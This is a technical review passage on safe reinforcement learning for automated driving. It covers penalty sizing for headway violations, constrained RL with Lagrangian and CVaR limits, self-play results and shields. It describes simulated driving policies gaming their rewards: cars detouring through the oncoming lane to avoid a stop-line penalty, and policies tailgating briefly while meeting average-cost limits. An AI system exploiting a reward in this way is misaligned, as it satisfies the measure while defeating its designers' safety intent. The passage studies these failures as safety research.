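A penalty of about 14 is enough at one decision per second when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the violation comes three seconds after the last chance to avoid it. At ten decisions per second, the penalty must be about 236, because the violation is 30 steps away and the penalty is discounted to 4% of its size. Part of the increase is an artefact, since ten decisions per second also earn up to ten times as much reward. The last column of the table corrects for this, and the table also includes a case where the discount is 0.9 per second instead of per decision.

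| Decisions per second | $\gamma$ per decision | Sufficient penalty | In units of one second's maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 236 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.9895 | 131 | 13 |

A designer who raises the decision rate without adjusting the discount factor thus makes the policy more short-sighted and weakens the penalty.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The viability kernel is the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. A car that is too close and too fast to stop has left the kernel, even before it hits anything. If the time between leaving the kernel and failing has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy stay inside, and any larger penalty also works. For a failure that ends the drive, such as a crash, the paper's formula gives 4.7 and 227 instead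 of 14 and 236, because the vehicle earns no reward afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares safe and unsafe actions in the same way, but applies the penalty again at every step after the failure. In the one-decision-per-second example, about 0.4 per step is then enough. A headway penalty resembles this version while the violation lasts.

Massiani and colleagues also advise penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, which shortens $m$. This supports headway penalties, since a short headway often precedes a crash. In the example with ten decisions per second and $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty that arrives one second earlier need only be 82 instead of 236. The advice applies imperfectly to headway because a vehicle can usually recover from a short one, so the penalty also discourages some behaviour that would not have ended in a crash.

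Speed rewards increase the penalty needed. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave it 1 point per step for being near the target altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect reward while already certain to fail. A speed reward has the same problem, since a car can keep collecting it when it can no longer stop in time.

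The derivation assumes that even the slightest violation incurs the full penalty, but many headway penalties start from zero at the threshold. If the penalty curve is flat at the threshold, as the Ford curve is, some small violation can still produce a net gain at any finite weight, because the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the violation gets smaller.

### When the outcome is uncertain

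In traffic, a risky action causes a crash or violation only some of the time. If it gains $g$ in other rewards and causes the bad event with probability $p$, the policy rejects it only if

$$P > \frac{g}{p}$$

Suppose moving into a tight space gains 0.5 points and causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts. The penalty must then exceed 5,000 points. If waiting also carries some risk, $p$ is the difference between the two risks, and the required penalty is larger. If a crash ends the drive, the policy also loses its future rewards, which adds to the penalty. With rewards of up to 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, this loss is at most 100 points, which is small compared with 5,000.

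Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient penalty for tasks that end either safely or unsafely:

$$P > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

$R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task, in steps. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, there is a starting point where that chance differs most, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. For a 250-step manoeuvre with rewards between 0 and 1 and $C = 0.001$, the penalty must exceed 250,000. Two driving policies can differ by one slight touch of the brakes and have almost the same crash risk, so $C$ would be close to zero and the formula would give an extremely large penalty.

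The formula's guarantee is also weaker than that of the deterministic one. A large enough penalty gives the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, but that probability may still be well above zero. A car that never sets off probably has the lowest chance of crashing, and the theory rules out that solution only by assuming that such policies incur an unlimited loss.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a method that estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values seen so far. In a simulated navigation task, a robot trained this way failed far less often than one trained with a fixed penalty of 1, and less often than two methods that limit average cost, but it also earned less reward. The result supports the use of penalties, although each run ended at the first contact with a hazard, whereas a car keeps driving after a headway violation.

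A designer who would accept a few violations has a different difficulty, because there may be no penalty that produces the rate they accept. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe and one unsafe action, in which the designer allows the unsafe action 10% of the time. Below a penalty of 10 the best policy always takes the unsafe action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10 all policies score the same, including the one that always takes the unsafe action, so no penalty singles out the 10% policy. In driving the switch is less abrupt, because the best action changes at different penalties in different traffic situations, but the designer still cannot determine the violation rate from the penalty alone.

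### The variance argument of 2016

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), a year before they published the RSS formula, that no reward could make a learned policy safe enough for the road. In their example, the total reward $R$ for an overtaking manoeuvre is $-r$ if there is an accident and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes.

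A penalty of $r$ for an accident with probability $p$ lowers the expected reward by $pr$. If $pr$ is tiny, training may favour a reckless policy that completes more overtakes. To hold the accident probability to $p$, $r$ must therefore be much larger than $1/p$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest $p = 10^{-9}$, so $r$ must be well above a billion.

Such a penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. Their Lemma 3 gives a lower bound on its variance:

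$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge (p - p^2)\,r^2 - 2p(1-p)\,r - (1-p)^2 \approx p\,r^2$$

With an accident probability of $p = 10^{-9}$ per manoeuvre and a penalty of $r = 10^{10}$, accidents lower the expected reward by 10, but the variance is about $10^{11}$ and the standard deviation about 316,000. Measuring the average reward to within about 1 point would take about 100 billion manoeuvres. A batch of one million manoeuvres has a 99.9% chance of containing no accident, in which case the estimate includes none of the accident risk. If the batch contains one accident, the average drops by 10,000.

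Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy in the direction that seems to raise the average reward, so this noise carries over into the adjustments. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, but they argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate.

Their last step does not depend on the training method. An event with probability $p$ occurs on average once in $1/p$ attempts, so any method that learns from sampled drives needs at least about that many attempts to encounter it, which here means a billion manoeuvres. But this bound applies only when accidents arise by chance. A simulator can make them more frequent by starting drives in dangerous positions or by making lead vehicles brake hard more often than real ones do, if the designer knows which dangers to include.

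They conclude that the safety limits belong outside the learned part, and split the driving policy in two:

- **Desires.** The learned part chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, take the way from it, or keep an offset from it.
- **Trajectory planner.** The second part, which involves no learning, turns these choices into costs. If the label is "give way", for example, a trajectory incurs a cost unless the car reaches the crossing point at least 0.5 s after the other vehicle. The planner then picks the cheapest trajectory that stays on the road and does not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

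The last two requirements are hard constraints, so they rule out any trajectory that breaks them, however high its reward. But they are only as reliable as the predictions. The planned trajectory in the experiment also covered only one second, while a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 s to stop. A plan can therefore satisfy every constraint for that second and still leave the car unable to stop in time.

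Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the system on a simulated double merge, where traffic from two roads has to cross over within about 100 m. They used proprietary software and data and call the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". They report no accident rates and no comparison with a policy trained on penalties alone, so the case for the split rests on the mathematics.

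### Frequent violations and rare crashes

The variance argument applies to rare events, but short headways are common. In every row of the table, the penalty is ten times $1/p$ and a drive lasts 25 s, about the length of the double merge.

| Probability of the event per drive | Penalty | Variance of the reward | Driving time per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | about $10^4$ | 42 minutes |
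| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | about $10^6$ | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | about $10^8$ | 9 months |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | about $10^{11}$ | 790 years |

An untrained policy probably violates a headway limit on most drives, so it receives frequent feedback, and a graded penalty also reflects how serious each violation was. A collision penalty, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, is the same for a near miss as for a drive with plenty of room. The 2016 argument therefore has little force against a headway penalty, at least early in training.

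The difficulty of learning from rare events returns as the policy improves. Once headway violations occur on only one drive in a million, they are as hard to find and learn from as crashes that are equally rare. A headway penalty can quickly make common violations rare, but nearly eliminating them takes more and more driving.

The dense signal is also only a proxy for safety. As the earlier braking example showed, a car can keep the minimum headway and still crash when its leader brakes. A car may also learn to avoid the penalty without driving more safely. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) penalised simulated cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, and some cars learned to drive around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations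 in a separate test and attributed about 16% to this detour. A larger penalty for crossing the line would have made the detour more attractive.

### Errors near the threshold

The proofs above assume that training finds the exact value of every action. A neural network only approximates these values, and a large penalty makes the approximation harder. With a penalty of 236 and $\gamma = 0.9$, returns can range from 10 for a perfect drive down to about −2,350 for a permanent violation. An error of 0.1% of that range is about 2.4 points. If speed earns up to 1 point per step, driving at 30 m/s instead of 28 m/s adds at most 0.67 points to the return, so the error can easily hide the difference.

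Accuracy matters most near the threshold. With a fixed penalty, the true value drops abruptly as the headway falls below the minimum. A network tends to smooth out this drop, so if the minimum is 1 s, it underestimates the value at 1.02 s and overestimates it at 0.98 s. The speed reward pushes the policy towards this region because the shortest permitted headway often allows the most progress. Picking the action with the highest estimate adds to the problem because it favours actions whose values the network has overestimated.

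Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not hold for neural networks, and they leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. Although larger penalties do no harm in their theory, they recommend using the smallest sufficient one in practice, because large penalties can disrupt exploration and the numerical calculations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small grid world, where low penalties left the agent unsafe and high ones slowed learning.

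A designer can leave a margin by, for instance, starting the penalty at 1.3 s when the required minimum is 1 s. This absorbs small errors but lengthens the gaps. It does not help in unfamiliar situations, where the estimates may be wrong by any amount.

### Large-scale self-play

Since 2025, self-play has partly addressed the shortage of rare events. Copies of one policy control many or all of the vehicles in simulated traffic, and the policy learns from all of them at once. Sisask and colleagues trained two small networks this way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Each took 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor, and one gathered 630 years' worth of driving, close to the 790 years in which a one-in-a-billion accident would occur once. One processor can therefore nearly reach a sample size that looked prohibitive in 2016, if the simulator represents vehicles as simple objects instead of rendering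 camera images. But a single accident is not enough to learn from, and the 100 billion manoeuvres in the variance example would still take about 79,000 years of driving.

The best result comes from Gigaflow, a self-play system from 2025 that Sisask and colleagues set out to imitate. They cite its developers' figure of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Even though the measures differ, Gigaflow's figure is strong evidence that learning from rewards can make crashes rare, although its vehicles were driving among copies of themselves.

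Sisask and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on penalty size. They gave each simulated vehicle two random penalty weights between 0 and 1, one for hitting other vehicles and one for hitting the road border, and fed both to the network as inputs. The penalty grew with speed. A collision at 10 m/s with a weight of 1 subtracted 2 points, as much as the vehicle earned for reaching eight waypoints along the route.

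Vehicles with very low weights were more reckless. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two vehicles had a collision weight below 0.1. If the weights were evenly spread, such pairs made up 19% of all pairs, so they collided about four times as often as the others. But raising the weight of the border penalty above about 0.25 did not make vehicles hit the border less often. Sisask and colleagues suggest that hitting the border brings little benefit beyond very low weights. If so, most of the remaining failures are mistakes rather than deliberate trade-offs, and a larger penalty would do little to prevent them. The experiment did not test weights above 1, and one network had to learn all the driving styles, so a much larger penalty might still have some effect.

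Their reward contains no term for following distance, and they report collisions rather than headways. In tests on the driving simulator CARLA, the better of the two networks had 15 collisions with other vehicles, and in none of those they describe did it hit the back of the vehicle ahead. It did badly at other tasks, such as obeying stop signs and red lights.

### Traffic that differs from training

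A policy learns the crash risk $p$ from its training traffic. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points and accepting a short gap gains 0.5 points. The policy accepts the gap if it leads to a crash less than once in 2,000 times in the simulator. It still accepts the gap if real drivers brake hard more often and the true risk is one in 100. If simulated lead vehicles never brake hard, $p$ is zero and increasing the penalty has no effect.

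Self-play is prone to this problem because the other vehicles share the policy's habits. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. Sisask and colleagues tested their two self-play networks on recorded traffic scenes, with the other vehicles following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the leader. The networks collided in 4.32% and 2.20% of scenes, and Gigaflow in 0.43%. Since a scene lasts only seconds, even Gigaflow's rate is far worse than one incident in 3 million km. Some of these collisions probably come from flaws in the data, because the recorded human drives also register collisions in 0.61% of scenes.

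Sisask and colleagues looked at 56 failures, including collisions with the road edge. In 14% of them, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the ego vehicle hit it. They partly blame their policies' reliance on other vehicles to cooperate.

More varied training reduces collisions up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that the rate at which self-play policies caused collisions in IDM traffic fell from 42.8% with 10 training maps to 5.8% with 1,000. The rate was 3.2% with 10,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000, a difference within the margin of error. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving, the rates were 4.1% with 10,000 maps and 4.9% with 50,000.

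In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. They trained a policy with rewards for reaching its goal and for avoiding collisions and the road edge, then tested it on 1,000 highly interactive scenes with different kinds of traffic. A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, based on comfort and lane-keeping.

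| Ego vehicle | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner (PDM) | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

The self-play policy lost 22% of its score in IDM traffic and 35% in replayed traffic. But PDM lost 17% and 29%, and IDM lost 27% and 41%, although neither had any training opponents to overfit to. Much of the drop may be due to the other traffic being harder to handle, particularly the replayed vehicles, which do not react to the ego vehicle. The scores show that results in self-play traffic are too optimistic, but they are weaker evidence of overfitting than Distelzweig and colleagues suggest.

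Self-play can also improve behaviour behind a braking leader. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of a driving network, one of them trained with self-play. In the illustrated example, the self-play version slowed down early behind a decelerating car and steered around the car once it stopped. Across the full test, its collisions averaged 1.95 m/s, against 5.27 m/s for the other version. Lower impact speed matters for safety, but it does not measure how often either version followed too closely.

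Distelzweig and colleagues also combined their policy with PDM, a rule-based planner that drives as long as at least one of its 15 candidate trajectories is acceptable. Otherwise, the learned policy proposes several actions, and the system simulates each for one second before choosing one. On the interactive scenes, the combination scored higher than the learned policy alone in every kind of traffic except traffic controlled by the policy itself, where the scores were nearly equal. The score also rewards comfort and lane-keeping, so the improvement may not mean fewer collisions.

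## Learning under a limit on average violations

A designer who cannot tell how large a penalty should be can instead specify how much violation is acceptable and let training find the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning does this by keeping reward and cost separate. Reward covers speed and progress, and cost measures violations. The policy must earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays within a budget $\xi$:

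$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \xi$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. The cost can be 1 for every violation, or it can grow with how far the headway falls below the required minimum.

### A penalty whose weight changes during training

The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. It introduces a multiplier $\lambda$ and repeats three steps:

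1. Drive with the current policy in simulation and estimate its expected cost $\hat{C}$.
2. Update the policy as if each step earned $r_t - \lambda c_t$.
3. Update the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - \xi))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the policy's average violations are above the limit and falls when they are below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned weight on violations. The second step is ordinary training with a headway penalty, so the method only automates the choice of the penalty's weight. The multiplier has no further effect after training ends.

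Some violation rates do not correspond to any fixed penalty, and the Lagrangian method does not fully solve this. In the earlier example, an unsafe action gains 10 points and the designer allows it 10% of the time. With a step size of 1, a policy that always takes the unsafe action raises the multiplier by 0.9 per round, and one that never takes it lowers the multiplier by 0.1. If training finds the best policy for the current multiplier in each round, it settles into a cycle of one unsafe round and nine safe ones. The average over training is 10%, but no single policy in the cycle has that rate. A designer who stops at a random round has a one-in-ten chance of keeping the always-unsafe policy.

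Neural networks change more gradually than this, but they also oscillate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain that because the multiplier accumulates past excess cost, it reacts late and then overshoots, so the policy violates its limit during training. They added terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. This improved results on a robot benchmark, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from a standard Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes an update that includes the standard and PID versions as special cases, but tests it only in simulation.

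### Two policies with the same average cost

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, used time headway as the cost for a policy that changes lanes on a highway:

$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_t}{T_{\text{safe}}\,v_t}\right)$$

Here $d_t$ is the gap, $v_t$ is the ego vehicle's speed, and the threshold $T_{\text{safe}}$ is 1.2 s. This is Hou and Graf's linear headway penalty with the sign reversed and a higher threshold.

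Suppose the headway threshold is 1.3 s and the designer limits the average cost per step to 0.01. One policy always drives at a headway of 1.287 s, which costs 0.01 at every step. Another drives at 0.65 s for 2% of the time, with a cost of 0.5 per step, and keeps a safe headway otherwise. Its average cost is also 0.01, so both policies satisfy the constraint equally well.

The second policy is more dangerous. At 30 m/s the first policy keeps a gap of 38.6 m. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after 1 s, the ego vehicle stops with 8.6 m to spare. The second policy has a gap of 19.5 m during its 2%, and in the same emergency it hits the leader at a closing speed of 8 m/s.

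Counting violations instead of measuring their size makes the problem worse. The first policy then averages 1 violation per step and the second only 0.02, so a limit of 0.02 allows the second policy, which is dangerous, and rules out the first, which is nearly harmless. Squaring the missing headway helps, because the first policy then averages 0.0001 and the second 0.005. But a policy that drives at a headway of 0.65 s for 0.04% of the time would again have the same average as the first.

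Training may even favour the second kind of policy. If two policies have the same average cost, training favours the one with more reward, and a policy can often gain more reward by tailgating briefly before overtaking than by always following slightly too closely.

### Results with a headway cost

Huang and colleagues wanted to make training safer by reusing a policy from a simpler task. They first trained a "teacher" in a simpler highway environment, where it earned reward only for moving. A second policy, the student, then learned to reach the rightmost lane quickly without crashing. The teacher influenced the student in three ways:

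- **Intervention.** When the headway cost exceeded a threshold, the teacher drove for the rest of the episode. The threshold rose as interventions became rarer.
- **Reward.** The student lost reward for actions that the teacher would have been unlikely to choose. The Lagrange multiplier scaled this loss, so the teacher had more influence when the student was over budget.
- **Sample weights.** Training gave less weight to the teacher's actions when the student was unlikely to choose them.

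The baselines were Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, another method that uses expert intervention, and a teacher fine-tuned on the new task. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and each test used 100 episodes per random seed. The table shows results for medium-density simulated traffic and for a separate test in which the surrounding vehicles replayed recordings from US Highway 101.

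| Method | Cost, simulated | Crashes, simulated | Cost, replayed | Crashes, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided student | 0.11 | 1% | 0.73 | 9% |
| Expert intervention | 0.60 | 3% | 0.96 | 11% |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 0.84 | 3% | 1.01 | 10% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.68 | 5% | 1.08 | 15% |
| Lagrangian SAC | 1.69 | 8% | 2.31 | 39% |

The student did best in both tests and also drove fastest, at about 22 m/s. Its crash rate was nine times as high in replayed traffic as in simulated traffic. It crashed 75% less often than Lagrangian PPO across the three simulated traffic densities, but only 40% less often in replayed traffic. Some of the crashes in replayed traffic might not have happened on a real road, where other drivers can react.

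The costs are hard to convert into headways. Values above 1 suggest that the figures are totals per episode. If so, a cost of 0.11 could come from one step at 1.07 s or eleven steps at 1.19 s. Huang and colleagues report neither the cost limit nor the share of time below 1.2 s, so it is unclear whether any method met its limit.

Average cost was also a poor guide to crashes. A version of the method with only a fixed form of teacher intervention had a cost of 0.75, close to Lagrangian PPO's 0.68, but it crashed in 39% of episodes, compared with 5% for Lagrangian PPO. This may be partly because a crash ends the episode, which leaves less time to accumulate cost.

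The cost formula also overstates the headway of a faster vehicle behind, because it divides by the ego vehicle's speed for vehicles both ahead and behind. If the ego vehicle moves in at 20 m/s, 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, the formula gives a headway of 1.2 s and no cost, although the driver behind has a headway of only 0.8 s.

### Limits on the worst drives

A designer can limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a budget of 25. A policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has an average cost of 10, which is within budget, but its CVaR is 100. The Lagrangian multiplier would fall because it responds only to the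 average.

In tests of five standard constrained methods on three tasks in which simulated robots navigate around hazards, the CVaR (the mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes) was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, with mean costs of 47 to 87. Only one of the nine combinations of method and task met the average limit, with a mean cost of 19, and its CVaR was 139.

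Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints on the navigation tasks, including limits on CVaR itself. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped earning reward, but their worst episodes remained far over budget. On walking and running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept CVaR within budget and still earned high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. By that reasoning, a CVaR limit on headway should be easier to meet in light traffic than where other cars keep cutting in, but they did not test driving.

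*Saute RL* lets the policy observe how much of its budget remains and replaces its normal reward with a penalty once the budget is used up. On a task with a simulated car robot, its average cost during training was 0.22, and 99% of episodes had zero cost. The Lagrangian method with Stooke and colleagues' extra terms had a lower average cost than unconstrained training (13.72 against 19.88) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 68), so its worst episodes did not improve. Tetteh and Fleming also tested the remaining-budget approach on a different task, where it failed along with the others.

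Even a CVaR limit on whole drives may miss short periods of tailgating. Suppose the policy that spends 2% of its time at 0.65 s spends all of that time in one drive out of fifty. The worst tenth of drives then has an average cost of 0.1 per step, ten times that of the steady policy, so a CVaR limit can distinguish the two policies. If the policy instead tailgates for 2% of every drive, every drive has the same average cost and CVaR is 0.01 for both policies.

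In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to the reward of a policy that crosses intersections without traffic lights. They state that the policy still has no formal safety guarantee, and they add a safety layer that corrects its actions.

### Limits on every state

A limit on each state can detect brief tailgating. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines an average limit over the whole drive with a short-term requirement that the vehicle stay in safe states for the next five steps. Rules on speed, time to collision and heading define which states are safe. A neural network learns to recognise safe five-step sequences, and each constraint has its own multiplier.

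The short-term constraint is still a penalty, and it works only as well as the network distinguishes safe sequences from unsafe ones. In the published formulas, an output of zero or less means "safe" and a positive output means "unsafe". The training error is zero for a safe sequence if the output is at most zero, and for an unsafe sequence if the output is at least zero. A network that always outputs zero therefore has no training error but labels every sequence safe. Adding a margin between the two labels would fix this.

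Hu and colleagues trained on 20 simulated road maps and tested on 20 new ones from the same generator. Each collision or lane departure added 1 to the cost, and headway did not count toward it.

| Method | Reached the destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 27% | 1.57 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 63% | 2.56 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 71% | 15.25 |

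The combined constraints clearly helped vehicles reach their destination, but the difference in cost from Lagrangian TRPO, another standard algorithm, is well within the variation between test groups. An average of 1.31 collisions or lane departures per drive is also far from safe. Vehicles can reach their destination and still commit these violations. In a separate test at intersections, vehicles using the method arrived every time, but with an average cost of 0.64.

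Another option is to constrain the worst moment of the drive. With the 1.3 s threshold, the worst cost is 0.01 for the steady policy and 0.5 for the one that sometimes tailgates, however rarely it does so. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, explain why the Lagrangian method handles this constraint badly. If the penalty is the multiplier times the worst violation, with no allowance, the multiplier can never fall. It rises until every violation disappears, and the policy updates grow with it until training becomes unstable. Where cut-ins make some violations unavoidable, the multiplier would rise indefinitely.

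Yang and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their controller follows a planned path, with an allowance $z$ for its total tracking error. Training minimises the larger of the worst safety violation and the tracking error minus $z$. A search then finds the smallest allowance at which both are zero or less. The updates no longer grow with a multiplier, and Yang and colleagues report more stable training than with Lagrangian methods. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the multiplier but uses a network to set a separate one for each state.

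### Combined gradients and "near-zero" violations

Policy updates that improve reward can also conflict with those that improve safety. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) address this with DSAC-H, an algorithm that computes an update direction for each goal, then searches near their weighted sum for a step that improves both.

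Suppose the reward direction is (3, 0) and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum, (2.4, 0.8), improves reward but makes safety slightly worse, because reward has the larger gradient. A step of (1, 2) improves both and is close enough to the sum for DSAC-H to allow it.

The formal problem requires the expected total cost to be zero or less. But the cost for following distance is above zero whenever a vehicle is within 50 m ahead in the ego vehicle's path, so ordinary car-following breaks the limit. DSAC-H does not enforce this limit. It keeps the weight on safety at 1.0 throughout training, so in effect it applies a fixed penalty with a better update rule.

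Zhang and colleagues claim "near-zero safety constraint violations". Their evidence is that the ego vehicle had no collisions over 600 km in 50 simulated scenarios outside the training set. They do not report how often it followed too closely. If collisions are independent, 600 km without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one per 200 km.

The test scenarios were new, but the traffic was probably similar to that in training. Zhang and colleagues leave aggressive drivers and near-collisions to future work. They also limit the ego vehicle's braking to 1.5 m/s². At 15 m/s, with a 1 s response time, it would need a gap of about 76 m to avoid hitting a leader that brakes at 8 m/s². Its clean record therefore suggests that vehicles ahead seldom braked hard in the test.

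## Blocking unsafe lane-change and speed choices

Unlike penalties and cost limits, a safety layer can stop the policy from choosing to tailgate. This is simplest when the policy picks from a short list of actions, such as speeding up, slowing down, keeping speed, or changing lanes to the left or right, because the layer can test each one separately.

### How masks and shields work

An action mask checks every option for safety before the policy chooses and removes those that fail. A shield checks the policy's choice afterward and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both usually use the positions and speeds of the nearest vehicles in the current lane and in the lane the ego vehicle would enter.

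The table shows how a mask and a shield affect a policy that picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. The safety rule forbids "left" and "faster". The mask sets the network's scores for these two actions to a large negative number, which makes their probabilities practically zero and scales up the others. The shield replaces a forbidden choice with "slower".

| Action | Policy alone | With mask | With shield |
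|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep speed | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Slower | 16% | 40% | 76% |
| Right | 4% | 10% | 4% |

The mask preserves the policy's preferences among the remaining actions, while this shield substitutes a fallback action chosen by the designer. A shield can instead test the actions in order of Q-value, starting with the highest, and execute the first one that passes. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this gives the same result as a mask.

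*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its method automatically builds a shield from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, such as "the gap never falls below 20 m". The shield does not depend on the policy's internals, so a designer can retrain the policy without rebuilding the shield. In all the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most of them learned better. The main drawback is that the designer needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. In traffic, this model must include assumptions about other drivers.

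*High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) combined a learned policy with formal verification, which proves that an action meets a specification. The policy was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. It took 13 numbers as input and learned to stay close to a desired speed by changing lanes on simulated highways. It caused no collisions and outperformed a complex rule-based system. Pek, Zahn and Althoff point out that with verification, testing only has to show whether the specification is sufficient. A specification that covers collisions but not headway would still allow tailgating.

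### What the Ford check allows

Nageshrao and colleagues put a shield around the Ford policy, both in training and afterwards. It requires

$$d - (3\ \text{s})\,\Delta v > 15\ \text{m}$$

where $d$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed. Behind a leader that is 10 m/s slower, for example, the gap must exceed 45 m. When the ego vehicle is staying in its lane, the shield steps in only if this check fails and the ego vehicle is faster than its leader. The replacement action depends on time to collision:

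- **2 s or less:** brake at 4 m/s².
- **More than 2 s and up to 3 s:** brake at 2 m/s².
- **More than 3 s:** hold speed.

The shield also blocks lane changes that would leave the road. For other lane changes, it applies the check to the leader and to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. A lane change takes five seconds, and the shield keeps checking throughout. If the check fails, the ego vehicle steers back.

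An ego vehicle 16 m behind its leader, with both travelling at 30 m/s, passes this check because the closing speed is zero, although the headway is only 0.53 s. If the leader then brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same one second later, they collide about 4.5 s after the leader starts braking. The shield never acts on an ego vehicle that stays in its lane at the leader's speed, even at a gap of 5 m.

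The fallback can also produce short headways. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, and the policy never slows down. The check fails at a gap of 45 m, but time to collision is then 4.5 s, so the fallback holds speed. It starts to brake at 30 m, and the speeds match when the gap is about 5 m. The shield prevents a crash but leaves a headway of 0.25 s.

The 1.3 s minimum headway in the Ford system was therefore only a penalty. The hard rule covered imminent collisions and unsafe lane changes.

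### Training with and without the check

When the shield rejected an action in training, the program stored the situation, the rejected action and the reward for a collision in a "collision buffer". Actual crashes went into the same buffer. The replacement action and its outcome went into a separate "safe buffer". The policy learned from random samples of both, so it could learn that an action was dangerous without crashing. This did slightly better than prioritised experience replay, a standard method that reuses some experiences more often than others.

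The simulated road was a three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars. These cars sometimes changed lanes at random but never ran into the car ahead in their own lane. Training consisted of 10,000 drives, each lasting 200 one-second decisions or until a crash. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 20% over the first 7,000 drives and stayed there.

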